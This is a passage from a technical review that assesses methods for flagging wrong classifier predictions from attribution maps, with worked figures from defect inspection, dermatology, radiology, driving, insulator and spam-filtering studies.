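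ΔIoU does catch some confident errors. The confidence rule also caught at most 2 of the 10 defects that ΔIoU caught, so at least 8 had a confidence of 0.95 or more. Among the parts that the network passed with confidence that high, ΔIoU flagged at least 8 of the 17 defective ones and at most 64 of the 874 sound ones. ΔIoU therefore helped to distinguish errors from correct predictions in a group where this cut-off could not.

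It is unclear whether these results would hold on new parts. Dong and colleagues describe a training set and a test set, but no separate data for choosing the ΔIoU threshold. They write that a fairly broad range of thresholds works, but give results only for 0.2, and none for other step sizes or numbers of steps. If they chose any of these settings after seeing the test results, the counts are too favourable.

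Defects are also unusually common in the test data, appearing in 11% of the parts in KolektorSDD2. Božič and colleagues note that in large-scale production, defective items are often a hundred to a million times rarer than sound ones. If one part in a thousand were defective and all other rates stayed the same, flag precision would fall to about 0.1% for both the confidence rule and ΔIoU.

A factory could also improve the classifier or lower the score at which it rejects a part. Tabernik and colleagues calculated how many images of sound parts their network would reject if they lowered its threshold until it missed no defects. It would reject 3 of the 399 images in KolektorSDD, compared with 7 for a commercial program and 68 and 108 for two standard networks. ΔIoU flagged 21 sound parts in a test set less than a third that size. The figure of 3 is a best case because finding that threshold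 requires knowing which test images have cracks.

Tabernik and colleagues also gave their network more help by training it on outlines of the cracks. Božič and colleagues measured how much such outlines help on KolektorSDD2, using average precision, which summarises how well a network ranks defective parts above sound ones. Average precision was 73.3% when they only labelled each training image as defective or sound, 83.2% when they also outlined 16 of the defects, and 95.4% when they outlined all 246. An inspector's time may therefore be better spent outlining defects before training than checking hundreds of flags afterwards.

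ΔIoU compares a class-specific map with a class-independent map of the same image, which appears to be new. It is not the first method to identify potentially wrong outputs, although Dong and colleagues describe it that way. Chow's rule did this in 1970, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested top-class probability for the purpose in 2016, and Dong and colleagues themselves review earlier work on estimating a network's uncertainty. They distinguish their task from that work by its focus on confident errors, but other researchers had already used attribution maps to predict failures.

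### Do Grad-CAM maps really differ between classes?

ΔIoU can work only if the defect map differs from the background map. If the two were identical, they would overlap equally with the FullGrad map, and every part would score 0.

*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) found that Grad-CAM maps for different classes are often very similar. For photographs that a network had classified correctly, the researchers computed maps for the two classes the network ranked highest. They then measured how much the top-scoring 5% of pixels in the two maps overlapped, and tested whether the median overlap was below 50%. Grad-CAM failed this lenient test on three of four networks, including VGG-19, which is closely related to the network that Dong and colleagues used. On the fourth network, it passed with maps from the last convolutional layer but failed with maps from a slightly later layer.

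Other studies suggest that Grad-CAM's maps do depend on the class. Grad-CAM did well in the test with patches on noise, and the tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) describes it as the only one of seven methods whose maps change much when the class changes. Rebuffi and colleagues compared maps for the classes that VGG16 ranked most and least likely, and found that Grad-CAM's maps tended to be opposites.

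The choice of classes probably explains much of the disagreement. A network's top two classes are often similar, such as two breeds of dog, and the same fur and ears can raise both scores. The least likely class usually has little in common with the image. In one example from Rebuffi and colleagues, the most likely class was a corgi and the least likely was a black widow spider.

A network that chooses only between "sound" and "defective" is closer to the second situation, because evidence for one class is evidence against the other. The results of Williamson and colleagues are therefore not a strong objection to the current ΔIoU. They matter more for Dong and colleagues' planned extension to several types of defect, since a crack and a scratch might produce nearly the same map.

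Williamson and colleagues propose a remedy, also named CASE, that could help there. It takes the gradient $\gamma$ for one class and removes the component that it shares with $\bar\gamma$, the average gradient for the classes that the network most often confuses with it:

$$\gamma^{\perp} = \gamma - \frac{\langle \gamma, \bar\gamma \rangle}{\lVert \bar\gamma \rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

Maps built from $\gamma^{\perp}$ passed the overlap test on all four networks. But the remedy would not suit the present two-class version. If the gradients for "sound" and "defective" are exact opposites, then $\bar\gamma = -\gamma$, the formula gives zero and the map is blank. Williamson and colleagues looked for such blank maps and found none among 4,774, but their networks had at least 100 classes. They also tested only correct predictions, whereas ΔIoU depends on the maps differing when the network is wrong.

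## Comparing the map with the region where the evidence should be

ΔIoU compares two maps of the same image, so it doesn't measure whether either map covers the right part of the image. Checking that requires a reference from outside the classifier, such as an outline of the skin lesion in a photograph.

Researchers score the match in several ways. The pointing game only checks whether the map's highest value falls inside the outline. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) uses images of polyps in the gut and measures the share of the map's total value that falls inside. An evenly spread map would score the polyp's share of the image, so 0.3 is a high score for a small polyp but no better than chance for one that fills 30% of the image. *TIxAI* (Ieracitano, Morabito and colleagues, 2025) accounts for size by subtracting the map's average value outside the lesion from its average value inside.

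### A warning system for skin lesions

Paxton and colleagues built a complete flagging system around such an outline. They tested it with MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, and with a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate. The system works in four steps:

1. It computes a Grad-CAM map for every class, not only for the predicted one.
2. It assigns each pixel to the class whose map has the highest value there. Paxton and colleagues call the result a global class activation probabilistic map (GCAPM).
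3. It compares this combined map with the outline of the lesion and calculates two scores. Attribute sensitivity is the share of the lesion that the map covers, and the attribute false-positive rate is the share of the remaining skin that it covers.
4. A support vector machine, a standard method for learning a boundary between two groups, receives both scores and the network's class probabilities. It decides whether the prediction is likely to be right, and if not, the case goes to a person.

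The last two steps adapt SafeML, a technique for monitoring a model in use by comparing new data statistically with its training data. In this invented example, the lesion fills the top row of the image:

| Cell | Melanoma map | Mole map | Keratosis map | Assigned class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | Melanoma |
| Top centre | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | Mole |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
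| Bottom left | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Keratosis |
| Bottom centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

The combined map covers two of the three lesion cells and one of the three others, so attribute sensitivity is 0.67 and the attribute false-positive rate is 0.33. A doctor who saw only the melanoma map would find it entirely inside the lesion. The combined map also marks a cell right beside the lesion as strong evidence for a harmless mole.

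If the two scores count every assigned pixel alike, they don't record which diagnosis each pixel was assigned to. This example is based on that assumption because Paxton and colleagues don't specify which pixels count. Reassigning the top centre cell from mole to melanoma would then change neither score, and the class probabilities would be the support vector machine's only information about the competing diagnosis.

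The test images covered three types of lesion from each of two public collections of skin photographs, ISIC 2017 and ISIC 2019. Paxton and colleagues blurred them at five strengths, from 10% to 50%, to imitate the poor-quality images found in practice. The ranges in the table cover all five strengths. The last two columns show how strongly each overlap score correlated with the network's accuracy.

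| Images and network | Wrong predictions flagged | Correct predictions flagged | Correlation, sensitivity | Correlation, false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2017, MobileNetV2 | 74–80% | 9–14% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| ISIC 2017, transformer | 66–75% | 10–18% | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| ISIC 2019, MobileNetV2 | 83–85% | 6–12% | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| ISIC 2019, transformer | 83–89% | 4–5% | −0.12 | 0.03 |

These are good detection rates, but the share of flags that are right also depends on how often the model is wrong. For MobileNetV2 on ISIC 2019 at 30% blur, the system flagged 85% of errors and 8% of correct predictions. At those rates, 73% of its flags would be right if a fifth of all predictions were wrong, but only 18% would be right if 2% were wrong.

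The rates may be too favourable, though. Paxton and colleagues made the blurred images from the original datasets, and they don't say that they excluded the photographs used to train the networks or the support vector machine.

### How much of the result comes from the map

The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with the idea behind the system. For the transformer on ISIC 2019, overlap with the lesion had almost no relation to accuracy, and the slight relation was in the opposite direction from the one expected. Yet the detector did better there than anywhere else. The most likely explanation is that it relied mainly on the class probabilities. The overlap scores may still have contributed something, because a support vector machine can use patterns that a simple correlation misses. A run with the probabilities alone would show whether they did, but Paxton and colleagues report none.

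Their only comparison with confidence is weak. They calculated a normal range for the overlap scores and found that about 80% of MobileNetV2's predictions inside it were correct, and about 70% of the transformer's on ISIC 2017. Outside the range, accuracy fell to around 30%. Accuracy was also higher inside the range than among all predictions with a probability above 50%, so they conclude that overlap is a more reliable guide than confidence. But 50% is a very low confidence threshold, and, as with ΔIoU, a fair test would compare the two methods when each flags the same number of predictions for review.

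Even the correlation of 0.69 may overstate how useful overlap is for flagging unreliable predictions. Paxton and colleagues report similar correlations with the F1 score, which can only be calculated for groups of predictions, so they presumably compared groups of images. Overlap could track accuracy well across groups and still be little help in identifying which individual predictions are wrong.

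The false-positive rate never had a clearly negative correlation with accuracy, as it would if evidence outside the lesion were a sign of error. For MobileNetV2 on ISIC 2017 the correlation was 0.50, so the network tended to be more accurate when its map covered more of the surrounding skin. One possible reason is that a network that finds plenty of evidence produces a large map, which covers more of both the lesion and the area around it.

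The skin around a lesion may also contain real evidence, in which case the lesion's outline is too narrow a reference for the map. *Transfer learning with class-weighted and focal loss function for automatic skin cancer* (2020) describes a classifier whose Grad-CAM maps sometimes covered areas outside the lesion. The researchers tried to correct this by training on images cropped to the lesion, with margins of various widths, but performance dropped significantly.

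### How often errors have a map in the wrong place

*Explainable Observer-Classifier for Explainable Binary Decisions* (Alaniz and Akata, 2019), an early study of agreement between explanations and human judgement, used words instead of maps. Its classifier identifies an animal through yes-or-no questions, such as whether it has stripes, which a second network answers from the photograph. On 50 kinds of animal, the second network's answers matched human labels 97.2% of the time when the final prediction was correct and 84.0% when it was wrong. On 200 species of bird, the difference was smaller, with rates of 75.3% and 71.5%.

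Alaniz and Akata therefore suggest that users could identify wrong predictions by spotting a flawed answer. However, part of the gap arises because the classifier receives only the answers, while the human labels describe the true species. Answers that lead to the wrong species will tend to contradict those labels. In practice nobody has those labels, so the user has to check each answer against the photograph.

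*Classification of Cardiomyopathies from MR Cine Images Using Convolutional Neural Network* (Germain, Vardazaryan and colleagues, 2021) gives the counts needed to calculate flag precision for attribution maps. The network sorted 1,200 pairs of heart scans into normal hearts, hearts with thickened muscle and enlarged hearts, and made 22 errors. The map lay outside the heart for 11 of the 22 errors and 19 of the 1,178 correct predictions. Flagging those 30 cases would catch half the errors at a precision of 37% and a review rate of 2.5%. This is a strong result for a classifier that is wrong less than 2% of the time.

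No working system could have raised those flags, because Germain and colleagues inspected the map for the true class. That is also the map for the predicted class when the prediction is correct, but when the prediction is wrong, choosing the true-class map requires knowing the answer. They attribute only 3 other errors to a structure outside the heart that supported the wrong class. If software using the map for the predicted class caught those 3 and raised the same 19 false alarms, its precision would be 14%.

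*Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports an even stronger pattern in lung cancer scans. For three networks, the patches that LIME highlighted in misclassified scans were mostly outside the lungs in every case.

Other systems make most of their errors when the map covers the correct region. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that drafts radiology reports. On one set of chest X-rays, its map covered the correct region in 90.2% of cases, but its answer was correct in only 61.2%. So in at least 29.0% of cases, the region was correct and the answer was wrong. A check on the region could therefore have caught at most about a quarter of the errors.

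The developers compare this gap with a classification of radiologists' errors based on studies of eye movements. A radiologist may never look at the abnormality, look at it without recognising it, or recognise it but misinterpret it. Comparing a map with an outline can at best detect the machine equivalent of the first error.

### Correct predictions with maps outside the outline

A region check also raises false alarms when a network makes correct predictions from evidence outside the region. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a network to distinguish three types of brain tumour on MRI scans. It classified 94.9% of pituitary tumours correctly, but the map's peak fell inside the tumour in only 7.1% of those scans. Flagging every scan with the peak outside the tumour would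 send 93% of the pituitary scans to a doctor, and the network would have misclassified at most about one in 18 of the flagged scans.

The network may well have used a shortcut. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the scan that contain no tumour, partly because of how the slices were selected. If so, the flags would mark predictions that relied on the shortcut rather than predictions that were wrong, as in the experiment with the planted marker.

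Training can move the maps without changing the predictions much. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) penalised medical classifiers during training for evidence outside the annotated regions. In one network, a score for how precisely the map stayed within those regions rose from 0.14 to 0.63, and three other networks improved by similar amounts. Classification performance changed much less. If the evidence can move that far with so little effect on performance, its location is at best a weak indicator of whether a prediction is right.

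There may also be several valid regions. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan trained three networks to recognise smiles, all with an accuracy of 92% or 93%. The map's peak was on the mouth in 84% of images for one network and in 0.2% for another, which relied more on the nose. Software that checked for a peak on the mouth would flag almost every prediction by the second network, although 92% of them were correct.

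A correct prediction may also rest on only part of the expected region. In an example from *Shared Interest* (2021), a network recognised a tractor mainly by its tyre, while the human annotation covered the whole vehicle. This image would have low attribute sensitivity even though the evidence was on the tractor, but it would pass the pointing game.

Average scores over many images can help developers compare networks. Ieracitano and colleagues found that the least accurate of their six skin lesion classifiers had lower or negative scores, meaning that their maps were less concentrated on the lesion or even more concentrated on the surrounding skin. But a reviewer can't use these averages to identify which of a classifier's predictions are wrong. Ieracitano and colleagues had also removed 425 of the 2,750 photographs because of pen marks, rulers, bubbles and similar artefacts, and these are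 the images where a map seems most likely to highlight something other than the lesion. When they computed the maps with SHAP, the scores were close to zero for every classifier, because SHAP spread the important pixels thinly over the whole image.

Bang and colleagues found no dependable link between agreement and accuracy across 195 networks trained on everyday photographs. Some accurate networks had maps that agreed poorly with the human annotations, and some with good agreement were inaccurate. Average IoU also depended on the mapping method, ranging from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM but only from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients, so a threshold chosen for one method would not work for the other.

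### Getting a reference for a new image

Experts have usually outlined the lesions in research datasets, but a new patient's photograph has no outline. Asking a doctor to draw one would defeat the purpose, since the doctor would then have to examine every case.

Another network can draw the outline. ISIC 2019 has no expert outlines, so Paxton and colleagues generated them with DeepLabV3, a network that labels each pixel of an image. They first adapted it to skin lesions using the HAM10000 collection, on which its outlines reached an average IoU of 88%. The warning system worked at least as well with these outlines as with the expert ones in ISIC 2017. But ISIC 2019 includes photographs from HAM10000, so DeepLabV3 may have already learned from some of the same lesions, and its outlines would probably be worse on new images.

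The outlining network can also fail on the same images as the classifier. If a dark hair misleads both, the outline and the map may both mark the hair, and the software will accept the prediction because they match.

Otsu's method can outline a lesion without a second network by separating dark pixels from light ones. *CAMEO* (2026) reports that this works well on HAM10000, where most patients have light skin. The method assumes that the lesion is the darkest part of the image, which is untrue for lesions with little pigment and for photographs with hair or dark corners. On dark skin, the difference in brightness between lesion and healthy skin is much smaller, so a warning system that relied on these outlines would tend to be least reliable for patients with dark skin. Paxton and colleagues note that their images show mainly light skin and plan to study the effect of skin tone.

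A larger region, such as a whole organ, is easier to specify because the software doesn't have to find the disease first. Chapagai and colleagues used the chest. But this makes the test weaker, since a map can lie within the chest and still miss the disease. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* first scored whether its maps stayed within the camera's field of view, then dropped the score because it showed only that the maps avoided dark borders and overlays.

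*Gradient Attention Map Based Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Halimi Milani, Nikho and colleagues, 2025) uses the average Grad-CAM map of a network suited to the task as its reference, instead of an outline. The task was to assess from scans how far a joint at the base of the skull had fused, and the aim was to detect when someone had applied the wrong network, such as one trained on X-rays of misaligned jaws. For each scan, the method compares the map from the network being checked with the average map, using seven measures, including IoU. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classifies the network as suitable or unsuitable.

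It was right for 87.5% of 586 maps, with an AUROC of 0.935 for telling suitable networks from unsuitable ones. The maps of unsuitable networks had an average IoU of 0.32 with the reference, compared with 0.46 for suitable ones. Since the software marked the upper half of each map's values, two unrelated maps would score about 1/3, so the unsuitable networks did no better than chance. But individual scores overlapped heavily, ranging from 0 to 0.79 for unsuitable networks and from 0.08 to 0.78 for suitable ones.

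None of this identifies wrong predictions by the right network. The best network for the task was only 80% accurate, and Halimi Milani and colleagues did not test whether its maps were further from the average when it was wrong. For detecting the wrong network, comparing the outputs of the network's first layer in the same way, instead of attribution maps, raised accuracy from 87.5% to 99.4%. To detect the wrong kind of image, they also trained a network with an extra class for unrelated X-rays, and it recognised all 176 jaw X-rays in the test without any map.

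## Comparing the map with those of earlier correct predictions

Software can also build a reference without an outline by collecting the attribution maps of predictions already known to be correct and learning what they have in common. It then flags any new prediction whose map looks different. This requires labeled images, which developers usually have from building the classifier.

With such a reference, evidence outside the expected region is not suspicious in itself. For the smile classifier that relied on the nose, a peak on the nose would be normal. But if a network regularly relied on a planted marker, software trained on its maps would treat the marker as normal too. This kind of comparison can therefore reveal a shortcut only if the classifier uses it rarely.

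### Early systems for self-driving cars

Two early systems monitored networks that steer a car. Such a network takes an image from a front-facing camera and outputs a steering angle rather than a class, so it has no top-class probability to use as a confidence score.

Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a second network to predict a steering network's error from its attribution map. The second network learned from maps paired with known errors, not just from maps of good driving. They counted an error of more than five degrees as a failure. On gentle curves, with steering angles up to 30 degrees, the second network caught 42% of failures, compared with 18% when it received the camera image instead of the map. For angles between 30 and 60 degrees, it caught 56% with the map and 51% with the image. Above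 60 degrees, it caught 68% with either.

Giving the same network the raw image is a good test of whether the map itself helps. But Mohseni and colleagues don't report how many false alarms each version raised, so the map version may have caught more failures only because it raised more alarms.

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, needed no examples of failure. They computed maps for images of normal driving in a simulator and reduced each map to a single score. They tried three scores:

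- the average value of the map
- the average change from the previous map
- the error that a small network makes when it compresses the map and rebuilds it, which should be larger for unusual maps because the network has practised only on normal ones

The software raises an alarm if the highest score within a short period exceeds a threshold chosen to allow false alarms in about 5% of such periods during normal driving.

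To compare systems, they used the $F_\beta$ score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of failures that the system predicts):

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Values of $\beta$ above 1 give recall more weight than precision. Stocco and colleagues chose $\beta = 3$ because a missed failure is much worse than a false alarm.

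The test of ThirdEye used 349 failures caused by darkness, bad weather or deliberate faults in the driving network. With its best settings, ThirdEye predicted 99% of them, and 44% of its alarms were correct. Its $F_3$ score was 85 out of 100, compared with 57 for SelfOracle, an older system that checks only whether the camera image looks unusual.

It is unclear how much the location of the evidence contributed to this result. The first score is the average value of the map, which doesn't depend on where the high values are. The second score, as the paper defines it, doesn't depend on location either, because positive and negative changes cancel out and leave only the change in the average. The third score, which does use the layout of the map, reached an $F_3$ of 85, but the first two reached 83 and 85 without it.

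*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) later compared ThirdEye with two ways of measuring a network's uncertainty. The first, a deep ensemble, trains several copies of the network from different random starting points and measures how much their steering angles vary. The second, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a single network many times on the same image, with different neurons switched off at random, and measures how much the steering angle varies between runs.

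| Method | Alarms that were right | Failures predicted | $F_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66 |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 76 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% | 90 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% | 94 |

ThirdEye did worse than SelfOracle, which it had clearly beaten before. Grewal and colleagues had matched the length of the detection periods to the actual frame rate of each recording, which changed the scores of both older systems. They also chose the best settings for the uncertainty methods after seeing the results, which favours those methods. Even so, the ensembles were at least 24 points ahead. Stocco and Tonella had helped to develop ThirdEye, so the researchers are unlikely to have set it up badly.

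ThirdEye did best on failures caused by faults in the network, with an $F_3$ of 84. SelfOracle scored 57 on these, presumably because such faults don't make the camera image look unusual. The ensembles scored 93 to 95 on the same failures. Computing the maps also made ThirdEye 105 times slower than the ensembles, which is a serious drawback in a moving car.

### Learning what a normal map looks like

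Speed matters less when a drone has photographed a power line and a maintenance crew will look at the results later. Floreale and colleagues applied the idea to the insulator shells described earlier, and checking one image took about 0.4 seconds. Their dataset has images of 13,336 healthy shells, 2,564 with flashover damage and 1,204 broken ones. They trained two small convolutional networks, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV3 Small, on 70% of the images, and each was about 91% accurate on the rest.

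They then built the flagging system in four steps:

1. The classifier labels images of shells whose true condition is known, and the software sorts the images by predicted class.
2. The software computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class of each image.
3. For each type of damage, it trains a separate network that converts a map into ten numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. Training moves the maps of correct predictions towards a common centre and the maps of wrong predictions away from it.
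4. It chooses a threshold distance, using images that it held back from the third step.

The software flags a new prediction if its map is at least the threshold distance from the centre. Each type of damage has its own network because the maps of correct predictions for different classes often form separate clusters.

The network in the third step is called Deep SAD, for deep semi-supervised anomaly detection. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, designed it for data with many ordinary examples and a few known anomalies. Here the known anomalies are the maps of wrong predictions. Apart from a standard term that keeps the network's weights small, training minimises

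$$L = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{correct}} \lVert \varphi(y_i) - c \rVert^2 \;+\; \eta \sum_{\text{wrong}} \frac{1}{\lVert \varphi(y_j) - c \rVert^2}\right)$$

where $y$ is a map, $\varphi(y)$ is its point, $c$ is the centre, $N$ is the number of maps and $\eta$ sets how much the wrong predictions count. Before this training, the network learns to compress the maps and rebuild them, and the centre is the average of the points it produces at that stage.

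Suppose $\eta = 10$. The map of a correct prediction at a distance of 0.5 from the centre adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the sum, and moving it closer reduces that. The map of a wrong prediction at the same distance adds 10/0.25 = 40. Moving it to a distance of 2 reduces this to 2.5, and moving it to 4 reduces it to about 0.6, so moving it further would reduce the sum only slightly. Ruff and colleagues also tried subtracting the squared distance for anomalies instead of using its inverse. That sum has no lower limit, since a point can always move further away, and training did not converge.

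An ordinary classifier trained to separate the two groups of maps would rely on the maps of wrong predictions resembling each other. Deep SAD only requires those maps to be far from the centre, in any direction. This suits the task, because a reflection, a stain or a badly framed photograph can each make a network misclassify a shell, and the resulting maps may have nothing in common.

Floreale and colleagues treat the correct predictions as unlabelled instead of normal, because some may rest on shortcuts. The formula still pulls all of them towards the centre, so treating them as unlabelled only reduces their weight compared with labelled examples. Predictions that rest on a shortcut the classifier often used would still end up near the centre.

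Because there were so few wrong predictions, Floreale and colleagues raised $\eta$ to 10 for EfficientNet and to 100 for MobileNet, although Ruff and colleagues had found that $\eta = 1$ works well. For EfficientNet and broken shells, Deep SAD at first sent every map to the same point, which made the distances useless. Floreale and colleagues fixed this by slowing down the training.

The system was tested only on shells that the classifier had labelled broken or flashover, so it could correct false reports of damage but not damaged shells labelled healthy. Missed damage was also common, with EfficientNet recognising 74% of the flashover shells and 82% of the broken ones. The method that Dong and colleagues tested in the factory has the opposite limitation, since it checks only verdicts of "sound". For a power company, a false report of damage probably means an unnecessary inspection, while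 missed damage can lead to a power failure.

### A test on 49 shells

In one test, EfficientNet labelled 49 shells as flashover and was wrong about 16. The maps of wrong predictions tended to be further from the centre. Within a distance of 0.4, 7 of 35 predictions were wrong, compared with 9 of the 14 beyond it. The two errors that Floreale and colleagues present as successes of the method were healthy shells, one with misleading colours and the other with sunlight reflecting off it in a badly framed photograph.

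The results depend heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold distance | Errors flagged | Correct predictions flagged | Review rate | Flag precision | $F_{0.1}$ | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 3 of 16 | 0 of 33 | 6% | 100% | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 1.1 | 4 of 16 | 1 of 33 | 10% | 80% | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 10 of 16 | 10 of 33 | 41% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Floreale and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest $F_{0.1}$ on their held-back images, which was 1.9. With $\beta = 0.1$, precision matters far more than recall, so the best-scoring rule rarely flags anything. All three flagged predictions were wrong, but so were 13 of the 46 unflagged ones. The error rate among unreviewed predictions fell only from 33% to 28%.

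Reducing the threshold from 1.1 to 0.2 adds 15 flags, 6 of them on errors. Flagging 15 of the remaining 44 predictions at random would find about 4 errors on average, and at least 6 about one time in six. So the largest distances were a good sign of error in this test, but there is little evidence that the smaller ones helped. Drawing straight lines between the known points of the ROC curve gives a failure-detection AUROC of roughly 0.71.

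The strict threshold of 1.9 also made the system miss the shortcut that Floreale and colleagues describe as one of its successes. The classifier was right about the shell with the ID tag, and the software flagged no correct predictions at that threshold. It therefore did not send the shell to a reviewer, although the map was unusual enough for the researchers to notice when they examined the distances. The stained shell lay so close to the centre that no reasonable threshold would have caught it.

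### Results across all the tests

Floreale and colleagues repeated the test on five different splits of the data, for both classifiers and both types of damage. They compared the distance from the centre with a trigger based on a faithfulness score, which measures how well a map predicts the effect of hiding parts of the image. The table gives percentages averaged over the five splits, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

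| Classifier and damage | Distance: reviewed | Distance: flag precision | Distance: errors caught | Faithfulness: reviewed | Faithfulness: flag precision | Faithfulness: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, flashover | 19 ± 21 | 48 ± 37 | 33 ± 35 | 12 ± 19 | 58 ± 29 | 17 ± 29 |
| EfficientNet, broken | 11 ± 8 | 56 ± 25 | 24 ± 21 | 45 ± 42 | 16 ± 23 | 38 ± 52 |
| MobileNet, flashover | 15 ± 11 | 64 ± 21 | 33 ± 25 | 92 ± 11 | 29 ± 11 | 97 ± 4 |
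| MobileNet, broken | 15 ± 10 | 60 ± 31 | 44 ± 37 | 32 ± 25 | 25 ± 23 | 50 ± 50 |

About half or more of the distance-based flags were correct, at a review rate of 11% to 19%, but the system still missed more than half of the errors in every row. The standard deviations are also very large. For flashover shells and EfficientNet, the system caught 33% of errors on average, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, so it must have caught very few errors in some splits and most of them in others. A company that trained one system would not know which result to expect.

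Floreale and colleagues attribute the variation to the small number of errors for training and for choosing the threshold. For MobileNet and flashover damage, they trained three versions of each Deep SAD network, kept the best, and used more of the data to set the threshold. This reduced the standard deviation of the $F_1$ score from 0.19 to 0.10.

The faithfulness trigger was less useful than the distance in three of the four rows. For flashover shells and MobileNet, it sent 92% of the predictions to a reviewer. Its flag precision was 29%, hardly better than picking at random, since about 27% of the predictions were wrong. The distance's flag precision was more than double the random rate. Neither was clearly better in the first row, where the distance caught twice as many errors but required more reviews and had lower flag precision.

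Reviewing the flagged images raised accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points with the distance and by 9 to 26 points with the faithfulness score. The faithfulness score's gains were larger largely because it usually flagged many more images. These figures assume that the reviewer is always right, so the gain equals the review rate multiplied by the flag precision, which is about 9 points for MobileNet and flashover damage. If the reviewer were wrong in a fifth of the cases, some errors would remain and some correct labels would be changed to wrong ones, reducing the gain to about 6 points. The assumption is optimistic for photographs in which the researchers themselves had trouble telling a stain from damage.

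The method also depends on how the maps look. Floreale and colleagues replaced Grad-CAM with CartoonX, another attribution method, and got similar flag precision and recall for broken shells, at 43% and 40%. They report an average $F_1$ of 0.51 for this test. That is too high if all three averages include all five splits, because $F_1$ can never exceed the midpoint between precision and recall. On flashover shells, the system failed completely with CartoonX because the maps were too patchy for Deep SAD to learn from.

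Floreale and colleagues did not compare their system with ranking the 49 shells by top-class probability, which might have found more errors in the same number of reviews, or fewer. They also didn't train Deep SAD on the photographs instead of the maps, as Mohseni and colleagues had done with their second network. Without that test, it is hard to know whether Deep SAD detects unusual reasoning or just unusual photographs, since strong reflections and bad framing affect both the photographs and the maps.

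*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) includes the kind of test that is missing here, but for a different signal: the size of an explanation, meaning a set of pixels that is enough to guarantee the prediction. For handwritten digits and for traffic signs, the researchers took 500 correct and 500 wrong predictions and calculated the AUROC of explanation size and of top-class probability separately. They then combined the two signals in a detector, which they trained on 700 of the predictions and tested on the other 300. A similar test on the insulators would need only the probabilities the classifiers already produced.

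### Comparing topics in spam messages

Comparing maps of text is harder, because two spam messages can use the same trick without sharing any words. *X-MAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares topics instead of individual words. The researchers tested this on text messages that three standard classifiers (logistic regression, a support vector machine and naive Bayes) sorted into spam and legitimate. A language model had written additional messages to make the two classes equally common.

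The software computes a SHAP value for every word, phrase or other feature of a message. It separates contributions towards "spam" from contributions towards "legitimate" and selects the 200 most important features on each side. It then groups these features into 10 topics with non-negative matrix factorisation, which finds features that tend to contribute to the same messages. It adds up the SHAP values within each topic and divides by the total to get each topic's share of the evidence.

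The average shares for correctly identified spam form one profile, and those for correctly identified legitimate messages form another. The software compares a new message with the profile for its predicted class, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $p$ contains the message's shares, $q$ contains the profile's, and $a$ is the average of the two, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_m p_m \log_2\frac{p_m}{a_m} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_m q_m \log_2\frac{q_m}{a_m}$$

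It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the message and the profile have no topic in common. In this invented example, the classifier has labelled two messages as spam:

| Topic | Profile of correct spam calls | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes and money | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Links and phone numbers | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Meeting times | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Divergence from the profile | | 0.01 | 0.40 |

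Message B may be a note from a friend that contains a few words common in spam, and the software would flag it. But dividing by the total removes information about how strong the evidence is. A message with a tenth of the evidence in message A, in the same proportions, would also have a divergence of 0.01. Confidence would differ between these two messages, so confidence and divergence measure partly different things.

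In the tests, wrong predictions diverged more than correct ones. With logistic regression, the average divergence was 0.21 for correct spam predictions and 0.55 for wrong ones. For messages labelled legitimate, it was 0.05 for correct predictions and 0.12 for wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues also compared X-MAP with three published uncertainty scores calculated from the classifier's output. With two classes, the output contains only one independent probability, and all three scores performed identically. X-MAP was therefore in effect compared with the classifier's confidence, a comparison the insulator study lacks. Each row of the table gives the failure-detection AUROC for the best of eight versions of X-MAP, which somewhat favours X-MAP.

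| Classifier | Predicted label | X-MAP | Uncertainty scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Spam | 0.976 | below 0.976 |
| Support vector machine | Spam | 0.957 | 0.973 |
| Naive Bayes | Spam | 0.948 | 0.982 |
| Logistic regression | Legitimate | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| Support vector machine | Legitimate | 0.803 | 0.903 |
| Naive Bayes | Legitimate | 0.728 | 0.864 |

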